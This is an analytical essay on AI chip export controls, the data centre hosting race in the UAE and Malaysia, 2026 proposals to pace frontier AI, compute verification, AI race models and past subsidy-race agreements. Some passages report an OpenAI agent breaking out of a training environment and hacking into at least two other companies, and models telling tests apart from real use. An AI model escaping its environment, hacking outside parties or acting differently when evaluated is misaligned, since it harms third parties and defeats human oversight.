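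However, a complete American withdrawal is an extreme assumption, and a milder penalty would make loose checks more attractive. The penalty was also vague before November 2026. BIS now warns that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Import restrictions would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI, which would raise A well above the value of the data centres.

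A host can also limit the harm from a penalty by keeping another supplier available. If it can credibly threaten to buy Chinese chips, the United States has to accept weaker conditions. The credibility of that threat depends on how many good chips China can sell.

### The Gulf: stricter terms as part of the bid

The UAE began changing its behaviour well before it got large numbers of chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family, had used equipment from China's Huawei, which worried American officials. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and its investment fund soon sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement supported by the American and Emirati governments.

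During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a draft deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and prevent the chips from being diverted. The same week, Nvidia agreed to sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

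Although Washington had already announced the deals, the Commerce Department did not authorise G42 and Humain to buy chips until November 2025. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The delay suggests that the Gulf governments had to keep satisfying Washington.

The UAE then obtained much better terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it out of the missile group and into a group of trusted partners, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence or BIS approval. BIS says it will judge applicants partly on their compliance record. Approval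 for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they must either become American companies by then or apply again.

Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that the chief executive of Core42 argued the new status would strengthen AI security. Core42 gains from that status. Without licences, BIS no longer checks each shipment to an approved buyer in advance. It relies instead on records, an export control officer in the UAE, and the threat of removing a company from the list. That threat is real because G42's approval expires.

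It is unclear how much the UAE's tighter controls contributed to its export status. BIS cites the country's system for controlling sensitive trade, which it calls a regional leader, but also military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to Washington's Iran strategy. Saudi Arabia, which did not get the same status in that rule, is also a military partner with large investment pledges. It had both American and Chinese data centre operators in 2024, so its weaker break with China may help explain the difference, but a comparison of two countries can't settle the question.

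The Gulf states have also made themselves dependent on one supplier, Nvidia, and *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) warns that turmoil at the company could complicate their plans. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the Middle East had not changed despite the Iran war (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

### Malaysia: a boom first and checks later

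Malaysia could import American chips without a licence until November 2026, as long as the buyer was not Chinese-owned. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026. Its 117 approved data centre projects could need 23.5 gigawatts, according to its trade minister. All the world's AI-oriented data centres had only 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, so much of Malaysia's planned capacity may never be built.

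Johor benefited from its closeness to Singapore, but some of the demand came from Chinese companies that wanted to rent chips. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of power and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. He thought that up to half of South-east Asia's signed future capacity might not materialise under the new American rules. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it is consistent with lenders having paused about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres even before BIS published the rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

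Malaysia has tightened its checks several times, usually after pressure from Washington. In July 2025 it introduced permits that require 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American AI chips or moves them through the country. In October 2025 it committed to cooperate on export controls as part of a trade agreement with the United States. The permits covered chips leaving Malaysia, so they did not affect a Chinese developer that rented chips in Johor. Malaysia had no obvious reason to stop such rentals at the time, since the United States had not clearly prohibited them.

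On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Four days later, BIS published its new rule, which Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, asked Washington to clarify the requirements and investigated alleged re-exports (Bernama, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

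On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them services.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule does not ask Malaysia to keep Chinese factories out, so this refusal is less defiant than it sounds. It also leaves room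 for Chinese data centres, provided they don't use controlled chips without a licence.

Malaysia and the UAE both wanted data centres and both had business with China. The UAE needed American licences from late 2023 and cut its Chinese ties in advance. Malaysia, which did not need them, tightened its rules under pressure. The countries differed in other ways, including the UAE's wealth and military ties, but the comparison suggests that competition for investment weakens export controls mainly where a host can get chips without a licence. Now that Malaysia needs licences for buyers that are not American-owned, it has much more reason to offer strict monitoring.

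Licence requirements for particular countries can also push operators elsewhere. A non-American operator that struggles to get chips for Johor could look for a host that is not on the list. The limits on renting apply worldwide, so moving would help little if the operator wanted Chinese customers. It would help more if the operator only wanted to avoid the paperwork, which could benefit unlisted hosts such as India.

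### What the United States can reach through its companies

American influence over a foreign data centre can come from the company that runs it as well as from the chips. Richardson and colleagues measured influence through operators in a study of 775 data centre projects abroad. They searched 193 countries, first with an AI search tool and then with industry databases, and found projects in 123. Researchers checked every project by hand and recorded 26 variables for each, including the operator's home country. The projects represent about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

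American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 27 per cent, which accounted for 56 per cent of investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of all investment, most of it in China. American companies had some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in projects that made up 93 per cent of AI investment. Every AI project with available information about its chips used American designs.

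The most important gap in these numbers is the missing operators. Where the researchers could identify an operator, American companies ran about 75 per cent of the investment. If they also ran that share of the rest, the American government's potential reach would rise from 76 per cent of world compute to about 88 per cent. That is probably too high, because well-known American companies are the easiest operators to identify. The search prompt also asked about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured government-backed projects over private ones. The data predate the Gulf campuses and much of the Johor boom.

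| | American operator | Other operator |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Export rules, and authority over the company | Export rules, including limits on later changes of use |
| Other chips | Authority over the company | Mainly diplomacy and economic pressure |

The United States has the least influence over data centres where neither the chips nor the operator is American. Richardson and colleagues identified more than $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. They conclude that if export controls did not apply to these data centres either, American influence might depend on continuing negotiations with the host governments. Washington could still threaten tariffs or exclude the operator from American technology, but it could not withhold the chips and would have to persuade a foreign government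 or company.

An export licence is most useful before the chips arrive, although the November rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses them. Authority over the operator, by contrast, lasts as long as the company runs the site. BIS has exempted American-owned buyers from the new licence requirement in five countries, so hosts can more easily get chips through a company that Washington can regulate. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while Google or Microsoft does not, which favours the foreign companies over the local industry that Malaysia hoped to develop.

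### Has the United States joined the race?

A state such as Georgia gives up tax revenue to attract data centres. The federal government can drop a licence requirement instead, which loses it no revenue but may reduce its control over the chips.

The 2025 deal with the UAE came close to explicitly trading access to American chips for investment in American data centres. The UAE promised to build, invest in or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those on its own territory. The 2026 rule cited UAE investment as one reason for the new status, and it set a deadline for G42 and Core42 to become American companies.

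This arrangement has some security benefits. A government with more than $1 trillion invested in America has a lot to lose if its companies break American rules, and companies that become American come under more direct US authority. Matching investment also limits how much chip exports reduce America's share of compute.

However, requiring investment in return for chips favours rich hosts over careful ones. Malaysia can't match the UAE's offer, however well it monitors its data centres. An American official who hopes for investment also has a reason to overlook weak security at the buyer's site, as a host that wants a data centre has a reason not to scrutinise its tenants. Some of the promised investment would probably have happened anyway, just as some subsidised data centres would have been built without a subsidy.

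The United States has also used export licences commercially with China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse applications to sell certain chips there and introduced case-by-case review. President Trump had said the previous month that the government would take 25 per cent of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. According to the Federal Register, exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume the seller ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

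On 20 November, the day after the limits on renting took effect, Arab News published *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). A Malaysian official might reasonably ask why Johor should turn away Chinese tenants when American companies can sell chips to China directly.

BIS can choose which chips are sold directly to China and how many, but rentals gave Chinese developers access to the best chips in quantities that Washington did not control. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A country that expects to lose much of its data centre pipeline will find this reasoning harder to accept than Washington does.

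The November rule also covers only overseas data centres. A Chinese customer that can no longer rent chips in Johor could apparently still rent them in Texas, unless another American rule prevented it. There may be a security argument for the difference, since American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia. Even so, the restricted hosts are likely to see the rule as a way for the United States to compete with them for customers.

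### What Chinese chips do to American leverage

Washington can ask a host to give up at most the difference in value between American chips and the host's best alternative. If American chips are worth 100 to a host and Chinese chips are worth 20, the host would give up almost 80 to get the American ones. If the Chinese chips improved to 70, it would refuse to give up more than 30.

In 2025 China could supply few AI chips to other countries. The head of BIS told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to customers in China. The draft allowance for the UAE alone was 500,000 better chips a year. BIS had warned in May that companies anywhere might break American rules by using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it said depended on American technology.

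A much smaller deal tested that warning. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia evidently did not want to risk its supply of American chips for so few Chinese ones.

China could have supplied 3,000 chips with 1.5 per cent of Huawei's maximum output for the year. Even while its chips are scarce, China can therefore be a real alternative supplier for a small host long before it can be one for a country planning a five-gigawatt campus. The United States will probably lose leverage first over hosts with modest needs, including the African and South Asian countries where Richardson and colleagues found most of the Chinese operators abroad.

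American restrictions may speed up this change. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy Chinese ones, as does a host that loses access to American chips, and the extra sales help Chinese chipmakers expand and improve. Strict rules give the United States the most control now, but they also increase demand for alternatives, and hosts that accept strict monitoring only because they have no other supplier will probably drop it when they find one.

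## Would competition between hosts make an agreement to limit advanced AI harder?

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips, while several proposals from 2026 would restrict how fast companies develop AI, wherever their chips are. Nearly all of these proposals would bind developers, so a host government could not waive the limits to attract a data centre. But much of the checking for compliance would take place inside data centres, on the territory of governments that compete to attract them.

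### Whom the 2026 proposals would bind

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a one-sentence open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter is not binding and does not set a limit on AI development.

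The employees turned to governments because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

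In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei made a more specific proposal with three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each AI company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

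In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of possible US legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

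All of these provisions would bind developers. Three separate bills that Amodei supports, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, would cover chip makers (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Foreign hosts would matter mainly in the step that involves other governments. Progress on that step so far consists largely of a planned US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

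On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

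Their plan is also the most vulnerable to Karpf's objection to Amodei, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the industry should not police itself. An agreement among companies would bind only those that signed it, and a host could take in a company that had not signed.

### What checking would require of a host

Testing finished models is becoming less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Compute is easier to count because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe it, it is a bounded physical resource that comes from a few suppliers, so governments can track where it is and who owns it.

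A rough calculation shows which sites matter. The frontier AI laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 76,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a training run of this size takes

10²⁶ ÷ (76,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

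or about 38 days. A 10-megawatt site would need just over a year. Inspectors could therefore start with the largest sites, but they couldn't ignore the medium-sized ones for long, especially as chips get faster.

Foreign governments can find a 100-megawatt site without the host's help, because satellites show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. They can't tell from above whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Electricity meters would help them tell, and inspectors would help more, but the host has to agree to both.

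*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways to check compliance by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images and customs data need almost none. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the suspected government's permission, while location tracking and automatic reporting need changes to the chips.

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a more precise check. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the fingerprints matched the record. If a fraction x of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of k chips would include at least one of them with a probability of

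1 − (1 − x)^k.

If 1 per cent of the chips were involved, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors could therefore check relatively few chips, but they would need a complete list of the country's chips and the right to pick any of them. Malaysia probably could not have supplied such a list in December 2026, when its trade minister was asking Washington who the importers were.

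Other designs rely less on the host's records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers and verify what those customers say about their computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) combines six kinds of check, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A host would have to allow the devices and protect the whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and a whistleblower programme will not work well in a country that jails informants.

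The most demanding plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, roughly what seven electric kettles use, so clusters near the threshold could be hard to find. A host would have to search its own territory as well as let inspectors in.

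Governments also have legitimate reasons to refuse inspectors, who might learn trade secrets or see military work. Checks on training alone may also miss more over time. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training and from letting models use more computing power as they answer. A limit that covered these improvements would require monitoring everyday computing, which many more hosts would have to agree to.

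### The temptation to stay outside

To estimate how much a host could gain by refusing to join an agreement, take the world's AI compute as 100 units, with about 75 in the United States, 15 in China, 5 in the European Union and 5 everywhere else. Suppose the first three agree on a limit that removes a tenth of the compute they would otherwise host, or 9.5 units, and developers move all of it outside the agreement if they can.

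Let m be the number of outsiders that can power large sites, T the years a site takes to open, L the years the agreement lasts, and a the share of the necessary chips that outsiders can buy. The average gain for each outsider over the life of the agreement is then

9.5 × a × (1 − T/L) ÷ m.

The table applies this to an agreement that lasts five years.

| Outsiders | Years to open a site | Share of chips they can buy | Gain for each outsider |
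|---|---|---|---|
| One fast builder | 2 | 100 per cent | 5.7 units |
| Five fast builders | 2 | 100 per cent | 1.1 units |
| One slow builder | 3.5 | 100 per cent | 2.9 units |
| One fast builder, short of chips | 2 | 10 per cent | 0.6 units |

A single fast builder would gain more compute than the whole European Union hosts today, but few countries could build that much. If the industry reaches its planned 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, a 9.5 per cent share would be 4.6 gigawatts and use about 40 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The Gulf states could probably supply this, since together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Trinidad and Tobago would need to generate several times as much electricity as it does now.

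Five outsiders may be harder to persuade than one, even though each gains less by staying out (second row). Suppose an effective limit is worth 4 units to each outsider because it makes a disastrous accident less likely. A single outsider gains 5.7 units by staying out and 4 by joining, so it stays out, though a penalty worth 2 would make it join. With five outsiders, a host that joins alone gives up its 1.1 units and gains nothing, because the other four take its share and the limit still fails. Each therefore stays out, even though all five would be better off if they all joined.

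The agreement could solve this by taking effect only once all five had joined. A host would then gain nothing by refusing, because no investment would move to it. But a single government that cared little about accidents, or disliked inspectors, could block the agreement.

The length of an agreement also affects how much a host could gain by staying outside it. A host that needed two years to open a site would gain nothing from staying outside a two-year agreement, unless investors expected governments to renew it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China and would therefore require an international deal. If Lifland is right, hosts outside the agreement would have plenty of time to build sites.

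If the US government takes part, not every displaced developer would necessarily move, because the government could apply the limit to American companies abroad. Its export rules already cover companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. The five largest American hyperscalers hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they account for the same share of the displaced investment and can't escape the limit by moving, a single fast builder gains 1.7 units instead of 5.7.

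Denying chips to outsiders reduces the gain more than anything else in the table, and for now the United States could do it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China probably made 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and will make 1 to 2 per cent as many in 2026. Even if China stayed outside the agreement and exported all its chips, it could supply only about a fifth of the displaced demand. Chip denial will become less effective as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to negotiate early.

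The calculation does not explain what the United States or China would do. If only the small hosts agreed to the limit, the displaced 0.5 units would add less than 1 per cent to American compute, too little to affect whether the United States joined. Either country would stay out for fear that the other would develop more powerful AI first.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a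 disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It therefore overtakes whenever

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40 per cent.

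More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. With enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

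The model does not include hosts, but a host could shrink the lead, Δ, by giving chips, power and freedom from inspection to a developer in second place. The leader would then have less room to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger in the model increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so inspectors would do better to confirm that a developer has obeyed the limit without revealing how strong its models are.

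Subsidies also affect the race between AI developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their money between safety and performance. In the model, making compute more expensive for everyone improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to neglect safety to stay ahead. Subsidy races between hosts rarely favour one developer in this way, since several competing developers can claim the same tax exemptions. They are closer to a price cut for everyone, which could improve or worsen safety and probably has little effect at the current level of subsidies.

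Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that whether regulation helps depends on the length of the race. In a short race, developers that ignore safety tend to win, and regulation can help. In a long race, it is better under some conditions to let developers take more risks. A government would have to know which kind of race it was in, and it can't learn that from the models.

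All these models assume that safety slows a developer down or costs it money. Amodei argues that safety can also attract recruits and customers, and that competitors then copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says this makes those companies more interested in the practices. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, so it is weak evidence that the effect is large. Something similar did happen between hosts when the United Arab Emirates offered stricter security to get chips, although in that case the supplier was demanding it.

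### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to make hosts compete on strictness. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than individual companies, based on whether their governments had adopted common safety standards and were enforcing them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose production had used AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

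The plan borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits governments' oversight of aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Certification suits the data centre problem because it covers enforcement, so a host with a strict law but no inspectors could lose its certificate. The chip ban would also have the effect shown in the last row of the table above.

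The import ban is the weaker half. A car designed with uncertified AI looks like any other car, so customs officers would have to trace software through long supply chains. The importing country would also bear part of the cost through higher prices, whereas a government that acts against a low-tax host under the global minimum tax collects money. Fewer governments may therefore be willing to enforce a ban.

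The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could protect a project from inspection by calling it military. The United States and China could refuse certification and still get chips they make or can buy elsewhere, although losing foreign chips would still hurt China. Certifiers might also favour rich applicants, much as Washington cited Emirati investment when it relaxed its licence rules for the UAE. Certification would work best on medium-sized hosts that need foreign chips, but those hosts are also the most likely to gain from staying outside a limit.

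### Should democracies win the hosting race first?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry instead that authoritarian governments will host too much of the world's compute. They want the United States and other democracies, including India, to form a loose network that builds data centres quickly and pools electricity, capital and supply chains. They also want common standards, but their main recommendations are about building faster. They aim to shift the balance towards democracies without speeding up the industry as a whole.

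The argument assumes, among other things, that a country that hosts compute can influence AI rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would give a country or bloc leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that supply offline, as oil exporters can. They also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, and that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

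Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the point about the lead, since a larger lead (Δ) allows more safety. Some of the checks described above would also work better in democracies, because whistleblowers and journalists have more protection there. And if most large sites were in countries that already cooperated, there would be fewer hosts left to tempt.

But what matters in the model is the best developer's lead over the second best, and several of the closest rivals are American companies. Moving data centres from the Gulf to Canada would not reduce the competitive pressure between them. The incident that prompted much of the 2026 debate happened at OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is some evidence that open societies report their accidents.

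According to the figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, the United States had more than five times China's compute in 2025. It dropped its safety conditions on data centres that same year, so a large lead evidently does not produce rules by itself. Supporters of the coalition can reply that the lead is fragile, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and American voters increasingly oppose new data centres.

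The main harm from waiting is political. Governments that have spent years attracting data centres will have more tax revenue and jobs to protect, and China will probably have more chips to sell to a host that refuses the rules. Waiting matters less for how much compute the rules cover, because world compute is growing so fast that a later rule applying only to new chips would soon cover most of it.

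Members of a coalition would also compete with one another for data centres. France, which a democratic coalition would surely include, is already planning a joint project worth more than $30 billion with the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against subsidies and recommend that allies speed up approval of one another's projects. The allies could limit this faster approval to sites that inspectors could enter. They would then write the rules while they were still competing for data centres.

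## How have other subsidy races been restrained?

Governments tried to limit subsidy races long before AI. They made agreements on factories, aircraft, export loans and office moves, and how well each agreement held depended largely on whom it bound, who checked compliance and the consequences of a breach.

| Agreement | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU state aid rules | Member governments and the companies they subsidise | The European Commission, helped by rivals' complaints | The company repays the money with interest |
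| WTO subsidies agreement | Member governments, for subsidies to goods | Other governments, which can bring a case | The government ends the subsidy or faces tariffs |
| OECD export credit arrangement | The United States, the EU and nine other governments | The participants, through advance notice | Rivals match the offer |
| Kansas–Missouri truce | Two state governments, in seven counties | Nobody in particular | The other state may start bidding again |

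### The EU makes companies repay

An EU government that wants to subsidise a particular company must usually notify the European Commission and wait for its approval. Smaller or standard kinds of aid are exempt if they meet published conditions. If a government pays without approval and the Commission finds that the aid breaks the rules, the government must recover up to ten years' worth of aid from the company, with interest. This gives the company a reason to check that an offer is legal.

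A recovery order binds the host government even if it would prefer not to collect the money. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in tax from Apple. Ireland and Apple both challenged the order in court, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024.

For new plants, the rules limit aid to a share of the investment and reduce that share for very large projects. The full rate applies to the first €50 million, half the rate to the next €50 million and 34 per cent of it to the rest. In a region with a 30 per cent limit, a €10 billion project could receive at most

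0.30 × (€50 million + 0.5 × €50 million + 0.34 × €9,900 million) ≈ €1.03 billion,

or about 10 per cent of its cost. The rules don't allow regional aid for replacement equipment, which accounts for three-quarters of the cost of the 20-year American exemption in the earlier example. A company seeking aid for a large project must also show that the aid changes its decision.

These rules have not stopped subsidised moves. In 2009 the Commission approved €54.5 million of Polish aid for a Dell computer factory in Łódź that cost about €190 million, while Dell was cutting about 1,900 jobs at its factory in Limerick, Ireland. The Commission has since become much stricter about aid that draws a plant from one member country to another. Even the Polish aid was modest by American standards, as North Carolina had promised Dell more than $240 million in 2004 for a factory that cost around $100 million.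 Two deals with one company can't prove that the EU's limits caused the difference, though limits of this kind would have that effect.

EU state aid rules restrict how governments subsidise companies more than how much they spend. EU governments gave about €187 billion of state aid in 2023, roughly 1.1 per cent of GDP, up from about 0.8 per cent in 2019. The rise was partly due to looser rules after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 the Commission also began letting governments match subsidies offered outside Europe, mainly in response to American support for clean technology. Germany used this rule to offer the Swedish battery maker Northvolt €902 million for a plant that might otherwise have gone to the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Agreements among some governments are hard to keep strict while a large rival outside them still offers subsidies.

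### The WTO acts late and covers goods

The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement of 1995 bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. Governments can challenge other subsidies that harm their industries. All members are supposed to report their subsidies regularly, but around half miss the deadlines, so a government usually has to find out about a rival's subsidy for itself.

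A government that loses a WTO subsidy case must withdraw the subsidy or accept tariffs on its exports, though the company normally keeps what it has already received. The threat of tariffs has worked against some determined governments. The United States repealed a tax break for exporters in 2004 after the WTO authorised the EU to impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. In the dispute over aircraft subsidies, Washington state ended a reduced tax rate for Boeing and other aerospace manufacturers in 2020, about 15 years after the EU first complained.

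Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. India did this after a panel ruled against several of its export subsidies in 2019.

The WTO's ban on export subsidies applies to goods, and data centres sell services. India gives a tax holiday to foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres, whereas a similar tax break for exporting steel would probably be illegal. The WTO's agreement on services requires members to negotiate limits on subsidies, but they have never agreed on any. A host would break existing rules if it gave tax breaks only to data centres that used locally made servers, but a plain exemption for imported chips is hard to challenge.

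### Export lenders match each other's offers

Governments often lend cheaply to foreign buyers of their exporters' products. In 1978 a group of rich countries agreed on minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for these loans. Their arrangement, which the OECD hosts, is not legally binding. A participant that wants to offer better terms has to tell the others in advance, and they may match them. If they do, the first government pays more without gaining an advantage.

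The US Treasury has estimated that the arrangement saves American taxpayers about $800 million a year. But China never joined. According to the US Export-Import Bank, the arrangement covered nearly all official export lending in the late 1990s but only about a third by 2013. The participants loosened their own terms in 2023, partly to compete with lenders outside the group.

Matching works for loans because interest rates are easy to compare. A data centre offer may combine land, electricity, tax breaks and a faster permit, and the host often keeps some of the terms secret. Hosts would have to publish their offers before they could use matching to restrain each other.

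### The Kansas–Missouri truce

The Kansas City metropolitan area spans the border between Kansas and Missouri, and for years each state paid companies to move across it. Kim (2023), in *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination*, reports that from 2009 to 2019 Kansas spent $199 million to attract 76 companies with 7,449 jobs, while Missouri spent $212 million to attract 35 companies with 6,565 jobs. Together the states paid $411 million for a net shift of 884 jobs to Kansas, or about $465,000 per job.

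Kim's model predicts that two neighbouring states gain most from a truce if a company would stay in the area anyway and its benefits mostly go to the state that hosts it. If the benefits spread across the whole area, each state has less reason to bid. But a governor can take credit for winning a company even when residents lose money, so governors may keep bidding when a truce would help their voters.

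Missouri proposed a truce in its subsidy race with Kansas in 2014. Kansas's governor, Sam Brownback, turned it down because he needed job growth in his state to show that his large tax cuts were working. Another attempt failed in 2016. The states' new governors agreed on a truce in 2019, after the race had become unpopular.

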